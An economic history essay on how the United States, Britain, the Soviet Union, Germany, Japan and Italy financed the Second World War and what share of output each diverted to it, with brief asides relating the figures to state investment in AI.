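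Congress soon lost its willingness to raise taxes. Roosevelt asked for $16 billion of new taxes in January 1943 and later lowered his request to $10.5 billion, about 5 percent of that year's GDP. Congress passed a bill worth $2.3 billion. Members of the House tax committee argued that revenue already on its way, along with spending cuts, price and wage controls and rationing, would be enough. Roosevelt vetoed the bill as relief "not for the needy but for the greedy". No president had vetoed a tax bill before, and Congress overrode him within a week. Lawmakers would not raise taxes much further, but they kept funding a war that was taking more than 40 percent of output.

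Earlier laws kept raising money, and federal receipts rose from 6.7 percent of GDP in 1941 to 11.8 percent in 1943 and 19.8 percent in 1945, according to the Tax Foundation. In January 1941 Roosevelt had hoped to cover about two thirds of the cost from taxes, but by Tassava's figures taxes paid for $136.8 billion of a total of $304 billion, or 45 percent. The Treasury borrowed the other $167.2 billion. Federal debt rose from roughly 50 percent of GDP in 1940 to more than 100 percent in 1945.

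War bonds were the most visible part of the borrowing, and they were easier to accept than taxes because buyers expected their money back. Celebrities advertised the bonds, and employers deducted the price from the wages of workers who signed up. Tassava reports that 85 million Americans had bought more than $185 billion of them by 1946. That is more than the government borrowed for the whole war, so the figure probably includes bonds that people later cashed in and some that companies bought.

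The Federal Reserve made government borrowing cheap. From April 1942 it offered to buy short-term Treasury bills at a yield of 0.375 percent, and it capped the yield on long-term government bonds at about 2.5 percent. If private lenders demanded higher yields, the Federal Reserve bought the securities with newly created money. The Treasury could therefore borrow as much as it needed without driving up interest rates. The new money added to inflationary pressure, and the government held prices down by law.

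Lenders later lost purchasing power to inflation. Tassava puts inflation at 3.5 percent a year from April 1942 to June 1946, when price controls were strictest, and at an annual rate of 28 percent over the next six months. Prices therefore rose by about 30 percent over the whole period. A bond earning the full 2.9 percent interest would have grown by only about 14 percent, so by the end of 1946 its holder's money bought roughly an eighth less. People who cashed in early lost more. The loss was in effect another tax on savers, but Congress never had to vote for it, and few people could have foreseen it in 1942.

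### Making the burden look fair

Many Americans resented anyone profiting from the war, and Roosevelt asked for a steep tax on war profits in July 1940. Congress passed a tax on profits above a company's "normal" level. Companies could define normal as their average profit before the war or as a set return on the capital they had invested, and they picked whichever left them owing less. Critics at the time called the law too generous, and even at the 90 percent rate of 1942, relief provisions reduced what many firms paid. The tax still raised a lot of money. Corporate taxes of all kinds brought in 43 percent of federal revenue in 1943, against 30 percent from individual income tax, according to the Museum of American Finance. By 1945 the individual share was 40 percent and the corporate share 33 percent.

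Price controls protected people whose incomes did not keep up with the boom. In the six months before April 1942, prices rose at an annual rate of 10.3 percent. The Office of Price Administration then ordered sellers not to charge more than they had in March 1942. Inflation fell by two thirds, at least as measured by official prices.

When the government holds prices down, goods sell out, and they go to whoever gets to the shop first or knows the owner. The Office of Price Administration therefore rationed sugar, gasoline, meat and other scarce goods. It gave each household books of stamps, and a buyer had to hand over stamps as well as money, so rich families could not legally buy more sugar than their neighbours.

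In July 1942 the National War Labor Board limited wage increases to about 15 percent, matching the rise in the cost of living between January 1941 and May 1942. Union leaders had promised soon after Pearl Harbor not to strike during the war. In return, the board required that new employees in workplaces with recognised unions count as members and pay dues. Union membership grew from 10.5 million in 1941 to 14.75 million in 1945, a record 35.5 percent of workers outside farming. Wages still rose by about 65 percent over the war, because the limit restrained rates of pay more than total earnings, and workers earned more by working overtime and moving into better jobs.

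### Did the draft make the rich pay?

Scheve and Stasavage (2015) argue in *Taxing the Rich* that democracies tax the rich heavily when people think the state has favoured the rich in some other way. In big wars, a mass army creates that belief, because the government orders ordinary young men to risk their lives while older and wealthier people stay at home and often earn more. Heavy taxes on the wealthy then look like compensation. The slogan of the First World War was the "conscription of wealth". In Canada, the government announced conscription in May 1917 and in July introduced an income tax, which the finance minister had rejected as late as April.

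Their main evidence is a set of top income tax rates for 20 countries from 1800 to 2013. They compare countries that mobilized for a mass war with countries that did not, allowing for changes common to all countries and for each country's usual level. The Russell Sage Foundation's *The Conscription of Wealth* defines a mass war as an interstate war with at least 2 percent of the population in the military. The United States was far above that threshold in 1944, with about one person in twelve in uniform, and some 10 million of the 16 million Americans who served in the war were conscripts. In the five-year data, a mass war is associated with a top rate 17 percentage points higher, or 15 points higher after controlling for the previous rate. Extending the vote to all men had no clear effect. When the two political scientists let the effect of war vary with whether a country held competitive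 elections, the estimate without that control is a rise of about 24 points in countries that held them and about 1 point elsewhere. With the control, the gap is much smaller and could be due to chance.

Scheve and Stasavage also read the income tax debates in the British Parliament. Less than 6 percent of the arguments about tax fairness appealed to compensation before the First World War, and 62 percent did after it began, according to *Taxation as Compensation*, Hemel's review of the book that grew out of this work. Other researchers have found a similar link between war and top tax rates, including Juliana Londoño Vélez, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015). *Democracy, War, and Wealth*, Scheve and Stasavage's companion study of inheritance taxes, again finds strong evidence for an effect of mass mobilization and little for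 an effect of the vote.

Hemel accepts that top tax rates rose with mass war but doubts that fairness explains it. He points out that if young men risk their lives, everyone who stays home owes them something, not only the rich. American top rates stayed above 90 percent for more than a decade after the Korean War ended, then fell to 70 percent just as the government was sending more troops to Vietnam. He suggests that bargaining power may matter more than arguments about fairness. Governments needed soldiers, most of whom came from families without much money, and those families could demand concessions in return. The two accounts are hard to tell apart because taxes on the rich would rise under both when armies are large.

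Other studies find that war's effect on taxes on the rich varies. *War mobilization or war destruction?* (Haffert 2019) finds that countries with heavy wartime damage raised top tax rates much less because they needed capital to rebuild. *War, inequality, and taxation* (Dorr and Shin 2020) argues that a mass war raises taxes on the rich only where the rich lack the resources to prevent it.

The evidence that mobilization led countries to tax the rich more heavily is weaker for the Second World War than for the First. Countries that stayed out of the Second also raised their top rates, so mobilization explains less of the rise. Scheve and Stasavage show that between 1937 and 1941 the total tax burden on a British income of £10,000 rose from 39.1 to 68.3 percent, while the burden on an income of £100 rose from 10.4 to 19.1 percent, a slightly larger proportional increase. In the First World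 War, the burden on the higher income grew fivefold, but the burden on the lower one not quite doubled.

In the United States the rich already faced high rates when the war began. The top surtax was 77 percent in the 1941 act and rose 14 points by 1944. The change was much greater for people in the middle, as the couple on $3,000 shows. Before the attack, the public did not want especially heavy taxes on the rich. In July 1941 Gallup asked people what income tax a family of four should pay to help with defence. The average answer for a family on $100,000 a year was $24,000, when the proposed federal tax was $52,738. For a family on $3,000 it was $140, when the proposed tax was $11. Most respondents probably had little idea what rich families already paid, but they were prepared to tax people much like themselves.

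Conscription may help to explain why millions of new taxpayers put up with the change in American taxes during the war, though it does not explain much of the change itself. A worker paying income tax for the first time could see that the government was drafting young men and taking most of the top incomes.

### How far people went along

Moore's *Public*, a 2005 Gallup report, gives the wartime share of people who regarded the income tax they had to pay as fair. It was 85 percent in February 1943, 90 percent in February 1944, 87 percent a month later and 85 percent in March 1945. A recent Gallup figure is 46 percent. The wartime figures are striking because most of these people had only just started paying income tax and the rates were so high.

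People may have said yes partly because saying no seemed unpatriotic, so their behaviour is a useful check. The income tax came closest to trouble in March 1943. Ruml's plan to forgive a year's tax was so popular that many people thought it had already become law, and officials worried that millions would not file a return. After withholding began in mid-1943, employers paid the tax before workers saw the money, so wage earners' compliance is weak evidence of consent. Shopkeepers, farmers and professionals had more room to hide income.

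Many people evaded price control and rationing, for example through black markets in meat and gasoline. Hugh Rockoff estimates that the official consumer price index understated true prices by 4.8 to 7.3 percent in June 1946, just before price controls lapsed, which gives a rough idea of the scale. That is a fair amount of evasion, but most sales still took place near the legal price. Some of the rapid inflation after June 1946 was probably prices rising to what buyers had been willing to pay for years.

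Local strikes remained common despite union leaders' promise not to strike, and close to two million workers took part in stoppages in 1943. The largest were in coal, where John L. Lewis led the United Mine Workers out several times that year against the wage limit. Roosevelt seized the mines, and Congress overrode his veto to restrict strikes in war industries. Most stoppages were short, and war production kept growing. But the coal strikes show that even during a popular war, a well-organised group would not accept a wage limit it considered unfair.

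### What consent depended on

The attack on Pearl Harbor mattered most for the decision to fight. Public opinion on entering the war had barely moved during more than a year of German victories, and the attack settled the question in a day. Its effect on Americans' willingness to pay for the war is harder to isolate, because war production was already rising fast and Americans had told Gallup before the attack that they would accept price controls and broader taxes. We cannot tell from one case whether Congress would have approved a share of 30 or 40 percent without the attack, but the single-vote margin on the draft in August 1941 is a reason to doubt that it would have.

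The early build-up met so little resistance because it brought wages to millions of families after a decade of mass unemployment. Economists still disagree about how well civilians lived during the war, but many civilians were probably comparing their lives with the 1930s. Congress stopped agreeing to large tax increases in 1943, perhaps because few unemployed people were left to hire and any further increase in war spending had to come out of what people already had.

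Shared sacrifice did most to win acceptance of the taxes and controls that reached ordinary households. Rationing, the draft, and the taxes on profits and high incomes were visible, so politicians could point to them when people asked why they should pay. The burden was often shared imperfectly, as the relief provisions for companies show. When Roosevelt vetoed the 1943 tax bill, he argued that loopholes threatened the tax system by eroding public support for it.

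Finally, people expected the burden to end when Germany and Japan were defeated, though nobody knew when that would be. In late 1943 the House tax committee was already opposing higher corporate taxes, arguing that companies would need money to convert to peacetime production and hire returning soldiers. In November 1945, three months after Japan's surrender, Congress cut taxes by $5.9 billion and abolished the excess profits tax. Public support for the wartime tax had depended on the war. The share of people who called their income tax fair dropped from 85 percent in March 1945 to 62 percent in February 1946, although the tax had not gone up in between.

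Part of the burden outlasted the war. The income tax never again applied only to the well-to-do, and federal receipts have fallen below 15 percent of GDP in only six of the years since 1941, according to the Tax Foundation. The military share of GDP fell much further, by two thirds in the first year after the war.

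## Britain and the Soviet Union: higher shares, with allied supplies

The United States had idle workers and factories, and no enemy army came near its mainland. Britain had less idle capacity, the Soviet Union had almost none, and both put a larger share of output into the war. Both also received supplies from abroad, so their military shares overstate what their economies gave up.

### How Britain got above half

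Britain rearmed late because the government held defence spending down until March 1938 to avoid disturbing normal trade. Harrison writes in his 1988 article that officials feared financial instability more than attack, even though many workers were unemployed. Defence took 7 percent of national income in 1938. In the six-power table, the military share rose from 15 percent in 1939 to 53 percent in 1941 and stayed between 52 and 55 percent through 1944.

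Most of the jump came in the first year, and the main reason seems to be that Britain had prepared for war. The historian David Edgerton writes in *The Economics of the Second World War* (2020), edited by Broadberry and Harrison, that the government had planned specialised arms factories long before the war. In 1940 Britain built more aircraft than any other country. Officials also had 50 million ration books ready when war broke out.

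British output in 1943 was 27 percent above its 1938 level, by Broadberry's figures, and Harrison calculates that growth since 1939 covered just over half of the war costs that Britain met from its own resources. Lower consumption covered much of the rest. Consumer spending fell from 78.8 percent of GDP in 1938 to 51.9 percent in 1943. Allowing for the growth in output, the quantity of goods and services consumers bought fell by about 16 percent, though part of that drop was food and clothing that soldiers now got from the army. American consumption rose slightly in the official accounts over the comparable period. By the spring of 1945, British rationing covered about half of consumer spending on goods, valued at prewar prices.

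The government also ran down the country's capital, letting houses and civilian machinery age. It used its control over labour to hold back investment and judged projects by whether they would pay for themselves before the war was likely to end.

Supplies from abroad filled the remaining gap. British net imports rose from 8 percent of national income in 1939 to 17 percent in 1940, the wartime peak. Congress did not pass Lend-Lease until March 1941, so Britain paid for its 1940 imports by spending gold and dollar reserves, selling foreign investments and borrowing. Lend-Lease then became the main source of credit. Over the whole war, net imports were worth more than a year of prewar national income, and in 1944 almost 40 percent of Britain's armaments came from overseas. Edgerton attributes this to Britain's wealth, its control of the sea and its ability to import a great deal while exporting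 very little.

Britain devoted about half of its output to the war for five years, partly by selling foreign investments and putting off repairs, which it could not have done indefinitely. The AI claim is based on a single year's peak share, which doesn't show how many years a country could sustain that level of spending.

### Keynes's calculation

In *How to Pay for the War*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1940) tried to work out in advance how much Britain could divert to the war. His may be the first explicit calculation of an economic limit, and it came out nearly two years before the American government's first estimate of GNP.

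Keynes needed to estimate the most the country could produce, how fast it could safely draw on its foreign reserves by importing more than it exported, and how much the war would use. Whatever remained was available to civilians. In the identity W = Y + F − C − I, he took war use W as given and solved for consumption C.

British output in the year to March 1939 had been about £4,800 million, of which the public consumed £3,710 million. Keynes thought output could rise by 15 to 20 percent once the country was properly organised, and he assumed an increase of £825 million. He added £450 million from reducing upkeep and new investment at home, and £350 million from abroad. On these figures, the government could raise its spending by £1,625 million a year without cutting private consumption. By late 1939 it had raised spending by about £1,500 million, which seemed to leave a small margin, but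 the extra output did not yet exist.

The £1,625 million comes from solving the same identity for W, with consumption held at its prewar level. It equals 29 percent of Keynes's enlarged output of £5,625 million. Britain was already spending about £340 million on defence in 1938, or 7 percent of national income, and adding this brings the military share to about 35 percent. Keynes then argued that the war would need more, and that civilians would have to give up all their extra income plus £225 million of their existing spending, which would bring the share to about 39 percent.

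Britain went well past that figure because Keynes underestimated both how much civilians would give up and how much foreigners would supply. His method was sound, but the result depended on these two guesses. His £225 million was a cut of 6 percent in private consumption, and the actual fall was more than twice as large. His £350 million from abroad was 6 percent of the enlarged output, while actual net imports never fell below 9 percent of national income during the war. He admitted that some people would call his estimate of the need a serious understatement.

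The rest of the book is about how to stop wartime wages from driving up prices. Economists call the excess of spending over the goods on sale the inflationary gap. Keynes wanted to close it partly through taxes and partly through deferred pay, wages the government would hold back and release after the war, when the extra spending might help prevent a slump. He added family allowances and a cheap ration of basic goods to protect poor families.

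The labour movement rejected Keynes's plan. According to *Keynes, the Labour Movement, and "How to Pay for the War"*, this was largely because it preferred direct controls on consumption, and partly because compulsory saving looked unpopular. Winston Churchill's coalition government later enacted part of the plan, alongside rationing, production quotas and central allocation of labour and steel. Prices rose by around 50 percent between 1939 and 1945, about half as much as in the First World War. Because so many controls were in place, it's hard to say how much Keynes's plan helped to limit inflation.

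By 1941 the tighter limit was labour. Harrison finds that Britain could sustain its war effort with roughly one worker in the defence industries for each soldier, and two more producing food, clothing and other necessities for both. Taking more men for the army would have left soldiers without weapons or war workers without necessities. In March 1941 Churchill capped the ground forces at two million, later raised to 2.4 million. At these ratios, about half the working population was available for war, close to the peak share of output that Britain devoted to it.

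### The Soviet Union: 44 points in two years

The Soviet government had been rearming since the 1920s. The defence share of GNP was just over 1 percent in 1928, 8 percent in 1937 and 17 percent in 1940, according to Harrison's estimates in the 2020 collection. Unlike Germany or Britain, the Soviet Union had no mass unemployment, so rearmament had to take resources from civilian production. Soviet living standards were no higher in the late 1930s than in the 1920s.

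Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and by 1942 the Soviet military share had reached 61 percent, up 44 percentage points in two years. It stayed at 61 percent in 1943 and fell to 53 percent in 1944.

The fall in output accounts for about half of the 44-point rise in the military share of Soviet GDP. GDP dropped from 417 billion international dollars in 1940 to 274 billion in 1942, mostly because Germany had taken so much land and so many people. Military use rose from about 71 billion to about 167 billion, which would have been 40 percent of GDP if output had stayed at its 1940 level. Higher military use therefore explains about 23 points of the rise, and lower output explains the other 21. Applying the 61 percent peak to a growing economy means using a share inflated by the loss of land and people.

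By the same rough arithmetic, the resources left for food, clothing, housing, schools and civilian investment fell from about 346 billion to perhaps 130 billion, even counting Allied aid. Fewer people shared them, because the land Germany held by 1942 had been home to 62 million of the Soviet Union's 167 million people in 1938. Resources per person still probably fell by 40 percent or more.

### Why the Soviet share depends so much on prices

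Harrison has estimated the Soviet share several times. Harrison (1989), in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944*, tried three sets of prices on the same economy, and the results are very far apart:

| Soviet military share, percent | 1940 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1988 article, 1937 prices | 20 | 75 | 76 | 69 |
| 1989 paper, 1937 prices | 18 | 93 | 101 | 91 |
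| 1989 paper, current prices | 18 | 51 | 37 | 29 |
| 1989 paper, approximate costs | 18 | 74 | 79 | 73 |
| 1998 chapter, 1937 prices | 17 | 61 | 61 | 53 |

The top four rows use net national product as the denominator, and the last uses GNP, which is larger and gives slightly lower shares. This difference explains only a small part of the spread.

Most of the gap between the Soviet military share at prewar prices and at wartime prices comes from changes in relative prices. Munitions prices fell by 40 percent between 1940 and 1944 as Soviet factories learned to mass-produce weapons, while average consumer prices rose more than sixfold because food was desperately short. In a hypothetical country, a tank cost 10 roubles before the war and a loaf of bread cost 1. During the war, the country makes 6 tanks and 40 loaves. At prewar prices, the tanks are worth 60 of 100 roubles, so the military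 share is 60 percent. If a tank and a loaf now cost 6 roubles each, the tanks are worth 36 of 276 roubles, so the share is 13 percent for the same output.

Shares at current prices are supposed to show what a country is giving up at the time, but Soviet prices were a poor guide to this. The government fixed official prices, so people spent their spare money in the unofficial markets where collective farmers could sell some of their produce. By 1943 food there cost 12 to 13 times as much as in 1940. Harrison points out that growing food probably took no more labour in 1944 than in 1940. Market prices were high because people had too much money and there was too little food to buy, so the 29 percent for 1944 is far too low. The 101 percent for 1943 is just as hard to believe, because it would leave civilians living entirely on imports.

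He therefore replaced the market prices of consumer goods with an estimate of what they cost to produce, which gave the "approximate costs" row. He acknowledges that these calculations only "give numerical expression to the prior opinions with which I started". The 79 percent is an informed judgement of where the true share lay between two absurd figures, and his later work lowered the 1943 share to 61 percent.

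Workforce figures provide a check on the spending estimates, as they did for the United States. By Harrison's 1989 estimates, soldiers, munitions workers and the people who supplied them made up between 53 and 56 percent of the Soviet working population in 1943. That fits a peak spending share near three fifths much better than one near four fifths. Britain's workforce share was about the same in mid-1944, at 55 percent on a similarly broad definition, though the two countries' figures differ somewhat in coverage.

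### Food and force

The Soviet working population fell from 73.6 million in 1940 to 46.6 million in 1942, mostly because of the German occupation, while the armed forces grew from 4.2 million to 10.9 million. The number of farm workers fell by more than half and farm output by nearly two thirds. Russia's economy had collapsed under less pressure in the First World War, when food stopped reaching the towns.

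In the early 1930s Stalin forced peasants into collective farms that had to deliver food to the state, which gave the government control of the harvest when war came. Later in the decade the government made peasants run down their private food stocks, taxed their livestock more heavily and set minimum amounts of work for every collective farmer. Harrison concludes in the 2020 collection that this prevented a repetition of 1917. But it also left the country with an inefficient farm system and a rural population with little loyalty to the regime. Low farm productivity limited the war effort too, because just over half of Soviet workers were in agriculture in 1940, compared with 6 percent in Britain, and the country could not release many of them without starving the army and the cities.

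Harrison lists leadership, national feeling, planning and rationing, along with force, among the things that held the economy together. He also notes that people on the spot moved factories east in 1941 without waiting for orders from Moscow. Some of the coercion did harm. In 1937 and 1938 the police arrested about 1.3 million people whom Stalin regarded as potential traitors and shot about half of them. The arrests disrupted industry and transport, and millions of soldiers still surrendered in 1941 and 1942.

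Soviet civilians worked about 22 percent longer hours than before the war, and by 1942 state and cooperative shops sold about a third as much as in 1940. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda writes in the 2020 collection that the Soviet Union was the only great power to suffer mass starvation. The war killed 26 to 27 million Soviet citizens. Battle and the German occupation caused most of those deaths, so the total does not measure the harm done by diverting output to the war, but the food shortage was worse because so little output was left for civilians.

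The Soviet case offers better evidence of an economic limit than the American one. Harrison thinks the home effort of 1942 could not have lasted more than a year, and that relaxing it in 1943 was necessary for the war to continue. The Soviet government could relax it because output was recovering and Allied supplies were arriving.

### What a state uses and what it pays for

A state's military share can mean the share of output that its war effort uses, W/Y, or the share that it finances at home, (W − F)/Y, where F is net supplies from abroad. Imported food or machinery counts in F as well as imported weapons, because it frees workers at home to make weapons. Harrison calculated both versions as percentages of net national product, using his approximate costs for the Soviet Union:

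| Percent | Britain, used | Britain, financed at home | Soviet Union, used | Soviet Union, financed at home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1940 | 48 | 31 | 18 | 18 |
| 1942 | 54 | 43 | 74 | 67 |
| 1943 | 57 | 47 | 79 | 64 |
| 1944 | 56 | 47 | 73 | 59 |

In 1943 Britain's war effort used 57 percent of its net product. Net imports covered 10 percentage points of this, and Britain financed the other 47 itself. The 47 percent is a lower bound because Britain already had net imports of 5 percent of national income in 1938, when it was at peace and paid for them with income from its foreign investments. If only the increase since 1938 counts as help with the war, the home share was about 52 percent.

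In the Soviet Union, by contrast, foreign aid more than covered the increase in war spending between 1942 and 1943. The share of output that the war effort used rose by 5 points, while the share financed at home fell by 3. Aid was worth about $3.3 billion in 1943, half of it military goods and the rest industrial goods and food. At the peak, the Allies supplied up to a quarter of Soviet aircraft, and American trucks and tinned food later helped the Red Army to advance quickly. By these figures, aid covered about a fifth of Soviet war use in 1943. If the same proportion holds for the revised peak of 61 percent, the Soviet Union itself financed war spending equal to about 49 percent of its output. This estimate is rough because it depends on the exchange rates Harrison used to convert dollars into roubles.

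Lend-Lease also appears twice in the Allies' accounts. The American government counted a tank sent to Russia as defence spending, and the Soviet government counted it again in its own war effort. Because the American economy was so much larger, the same tank was a smaller share of American output than of Soviet output. Counting aid only for the country that supplied it reverses the order of Britain and the United States. In 1943 Britain used 57 percent of its net product for war and the United States used 47 percent, but the war spending each financed from its own resources was 47 percent of net product in Britain and 53 percent in the United States.

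The home-financed share is the better guide to what a state could invest in AI, unless a richer ally would pay part of the bill. On that measure, Britain and the Soviet Union, which spent the highest shares among the Allies, look much closer to the American figure of about 40 percent of GDP than their headline shares suggest, especially since shares of net product run higher than shares of GDP.

### Nearness to the front and central planning

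Historians used to explain the differences in the Allies' war shares by how close each country was to the fighting and how centrally it planned its economy. The Soviet Union ranked first on both, followed by Britain and then the United States, and their war shares were in the same order. They reasoned that danger close to home stirred national feeling, which planners could use to increase weapons production.

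The timing partly supports the idea that danger raised war spending. Britain's share jumped in 1940, as France fell and German bombing began, and the Soviet share jumped after the invasion. But Britain could expand that fast only because it had planned its arms factories before the war, and about half of the Soviet rise came from losing output to the enemy. Countries nearer the front also didn't always finance a larger share at home. The United States, an ocean away from the fighting, financed a larger share than Britain did.

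Central planning does not explain the Soviet jump either, though it may have helped the country keep the share high afterwards. Until late 1942, members of Stalin's war cabinet ran aircraft, tank and weapons production separately, each by decree, and nobody coordinated them with the rest of the economy. By the end of 1941 defence output had multiplied, but steel, coal, electricity and transport were in what Harrison calls "an utter shambles". A single body took over economic priorities only around the end of 1942, after the share had reached 61 percent.

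In Britain, planning came earlier and worked more smoothly, but Broadberry suggests in the 2020 collection that historians have given it too much credit. Britain already had a strong civil service, a leading financial centre and farmers used to responding to prices, which made the economy easier to redirect. Comparing the two countries can't separate the effect of planning from that of danger, because the country nearer the front was also the more centrally planned. Both put more than half their output into war, Britain with rich markets and capable officials and the Soviet Union with collective farms and the threat of force.

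## Germany, Japan and Italy: very high shares before collapse, and one failure

Germany and Japan eventually put about three quarters of their output into the war, more than any of the Allies. Italy never exceeded 23 percent. By 1943 all three governments had good reason to think they were fighting for survival, so fear cannot explain why their shares differed so much.

### Germany mobilized early

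The German military share was already 23 percent in 1939. It rose every year, to 70 percent in 1943, and Harrison thinks it probably reached three quarters in 1944.

For decades most economic historians believed that Germany had mobilized late. In 1945 the economists of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, who included John Kenneth Galbraith, concluded that German factories had made so few weapons early in the war because Hitler had deliberately limited arms production, gambling on short campaigns. The historian Alan Milward later called this a Blitzkrieg economy, and thought Germany had given it up only after its army got stuck in the Soviet Union. Other historians added that Hitler feared losing workers' support, as he believed the government had in 1918. On this view, a political limit kept the German share low at first. Harrison himself took a similar view in his 1988 article.

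The historian Richard Overy, in Broadberry and Harrison's 2020 collection, argues that none of this was true. By 1938–39 Germany was spending about 19 percent of national income on its military, compared with 3 percent in 1914, and two thirds of industrial investment went into war-related projects. In May 1939, 28 percent of manufacturing workers were filling orders for the armed forces. Military spending rose from 17 billion marks in 1938/39 to 56 billion in 1940/41. Consumption per head fell by 25 percent between 1938 and 1942, compared with 13 percent in Britain. Women made up 37.3 percent of German workers in 1939, a higher proportion than Britain or the United States reached at any time in the war, although historians had claimed that Nazi ideology kept women out of work.

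If Overy is right, Germany's low weapons output is harder to explain. On Harrison's figures, Germany spent roughly a sixth more on the war than Britain in 1941 but built only 8,400 combat aircraft to Britain's 13,200. Part of the reason is that Germany had to pay and feed more than twice as many people in uniform. The historian Adam Tooze blames a shortage of materials. Overy replies that Germany had more steel, coal, aluminium and machine tools than Britain, and he blames poor planning and an army that kept demanding design changes. Tooze and the aviation historian Lothar Budrass think output rose later mainly because managers and workers got better with practice.

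Whichever explanation is right, Germany got far more weapons for its money later in the war. Between 1942 and 1944 its output of combat aircraft nearly tripled, from 11,600 to 34,100, while the military share rose from 64 percent to perhaps 75 percent. A state's military share can therefore be a poor guide to how much equipment it gets.

### What the occupied countries paid

Occupied Europe paid for part of this. The economic historian Hein Klemann, also in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, estimates that it contributed 93.6 billion Reichsmarks to the German war effort by the end of 1944. Adding seized goods and forced labour brings the total to 118.2 billion, or 28.6 percent of what the war cost Germany. Tooze estimates 25 percent and the historian Götz Aly 70 percent, though Klemann regards Aly's work as closer to journalism than to scholarship.

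In western Europe, German agencies placed orders with local firms and paid them with money taken from those countries' own treasuries and central banks. These created more money to meet the demands, so the whole population paid through inflation and shortages. Western European economies boomed from late 1940 until the autumn of 1941, when coal and raw materials ran short because Germany kept them for itself. France suffered most, though it paid less per head (955 Reichsmarks) than the Netherlands (1,667) or Norway (2,379).

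Germany also rounded up young people to work in German factories. Klemann finds that in western Europe two people went into hiding for each one taken, so the occupied economies lost more than Germany gained. Poor countries yielded very little. Eastern Europe had half of the occupied population but made only a tenth of the payments. Harrison notes that France alone supplied Germany with as much food as all the occupied Soviet territory, although Germany had invaded the Soviet Union partly for food and had not planned to depend on France for it.

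Britain and the Soviet Union each financed at home a much smaller share of output than the war used. Germany's home-financed share can only be estimated roughly, because Klemann's figures cover the whole war and Harrison's cover single years. If Harrison's outlays include what the occupied countries paid for, and those countries covered between 23 percent of the cost (payments only) and 29 percent (with seized goods and forced labour), then Germany itself financed war spending of 50 to 54 percent of its output in 1943, rather than 70 percent. That is close to the home-financed peaks of Britain and the Soviet Union, which were a little under half.

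The limited fall in German living standards also suggests that a good deal of the war's funding came from abroad. If German output alone had paid for the war in 1942, about half as much would have been left for civilian uses as in 1939. But consumption per head fell by only a quarter from its 1938 level. Cuts in housebuilding and other civilian investment could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

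### Japan: 76 percent or 34 percent

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its military share was 22 percent in 1939. The share rose slowly to 33 percent in 1942, then jumped to 43 percent in 1943 and 76 percent in 1944. Harrison calls the final mobilization a sudden, last-ditch effort.

Ono, in *Total War from the Economic Perspective*, a paper from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, gets an even higher figure of 80 percent for 1944. But Ono also calculates the share using only the payments that the military made inside Japan:

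| Percent of Japanese output | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All military outlays, current prices (Harrison) | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 |
| Military payments inside Japan, 1934–36 prices (Ono) | 19 | 23 | 28 | 34 |
| Private consumption, 1934–36 prices (Ono) | 40 | 35 | 31 | 25 |

The total rose by 33 points between 1943 and 1944, but payments inside Japan rose by only 6. The different prices may explain some of the gap. Most of it is probably money that the forces spent in occupied Asia on food, labour and materials. The military share includes these payments, but Japanese output does not include what they bought. The consumption figures support this reading. If the war had used 76 percent of Japanese output and households another 25 percent, nothing would have been left for investment or civilian government, yet Japan was still building arms factories.

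So 34 percent is a better estimate than 76 of how much a state can divert from its own economy. It still meant severe hardship. Japan's private consumption fell by 38 percent between 1937 and 1944, while the population grew by about 5 percent. By 1944 textile output was less than a sixth of its 1937 peak. The average Japanese person got 2,105 calories a day in 1941, 1,927 in 1944 and 1,793 in 1945. The health ministry's minimum standard in 1944 was 2,000.

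Japan depended on imports of fuel and other raw materials. According to Harrison, American oil sanctions prompted the attack on Pearl Harbor. By the end of 1942 Japan had taken Southeast Asian territories, including the oil-producing Dutch East Indies, with about 146 million people and a prewar output about four fifths as large as Japan's own. But their goods had to reach Japan by sea, and Ono writes that the Allies eventually cut the sea routes almost completely. When imports fell, Japan could make more weapons only by taking materials and labour from the rest of its economy. Farm output held at 80 to 90 percent of its 1931 level until 1943, then fell to 71 percent in 1944. Chemical output, which included fertilizer, fell from 1942. Harrison concludes that the loss of imports held back Japanese mobilization for years and made its eventual success self-destructive.

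Ono argues that Japan could not have kept up its 1944 level of war spending for a few more years, even with its sea routes open. In his simple model, output depends on the number of workers and the stock of factories and machines, and the country divides that output between war, consumption and saving, which pays for investment. If a government raises war spending by cutting saving, investment eventually falls below the amount needed to replace worn-out machines. The capital stock then shrinks, and output shrinks with it, leaving less for war. Drafting workers into the army also reduces output. A state can therefore raise its military share for a while by using up its capital, as Britain also did when it put off repairs.

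Ono thinks Japan could have sustained a share of 40 to 50 percent, about its 1943 level. He is wrong to claim that every power except the Soviet Union fought a long war within that range, since Britain and Germany were both above 50 percent from 1941. But his argument about using up capital doesn't depend on the exact number.

Japan's aircraft industry shows how shortages of particular parts can limit production. Monthly output of airframes rose from 306 in January 1939 to 2,541 in May 1944. The economic historian Tetsuji Okazaki, in Broadberry and Harrison's collection, studied a Mitsubishi works in Nagoya that bought many of its parts from outside firms. Until mid-1942 its output depended on the supply of special parts such as bearings and electrical components. After that it depended on ordinary machined parts, which mostly came from small workshops. Mitsubishi increased the number of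 those suppliers from 42 in 1939 to 101 in 1944. In December 1944 an earthquake and American bombing destroyed the supplier network around the city. Aircraft production at the works collapsed, and more money would not have helped much at that point.

### Italy

Italy's military spending peaked at 23 percent of the economy in 1941, about the share Germany and Japan had already reached in 1939. It slipped to 21 percent in 1943, the year the Allies invaded. Italian output fell by 9 percent between 1939 and 1943. Italy built 13,300 combat aircraft from 1939 until its surrender in 1943, fewer than the 21,200 Britain built in 1943 alone.

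The Allied navies caused much of the loss of imports that Harrison blames for Italy's low share. They limited Italy and Germany to overland trade with neutral neighbours, whose combined economies were little more than half the size of those of the neutral countries open to the Allies. The Axis powers never found a good way to share their resources, and Germany needed its own coal and steel. Harrison also thinks Italian industry's reliance on craft production, which made small numbers of products with care, held back weapons output.

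Italy's failure to mobilize a larger share may not have mattered much to the outcome. Ono estimates that Italian military spending in 1941 was about $30 billion in 1990 prices, a sixth of Britain's. Even Japan, with the highest share of any power, spent about $150 billion in 1944, while the United States spent about $670 billion. Harrison argues that a high percentage of a small economy is still a small amount. In a race between states, the size of the economy can matter more than the share its government diverts.

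### What decided how much a country could divert

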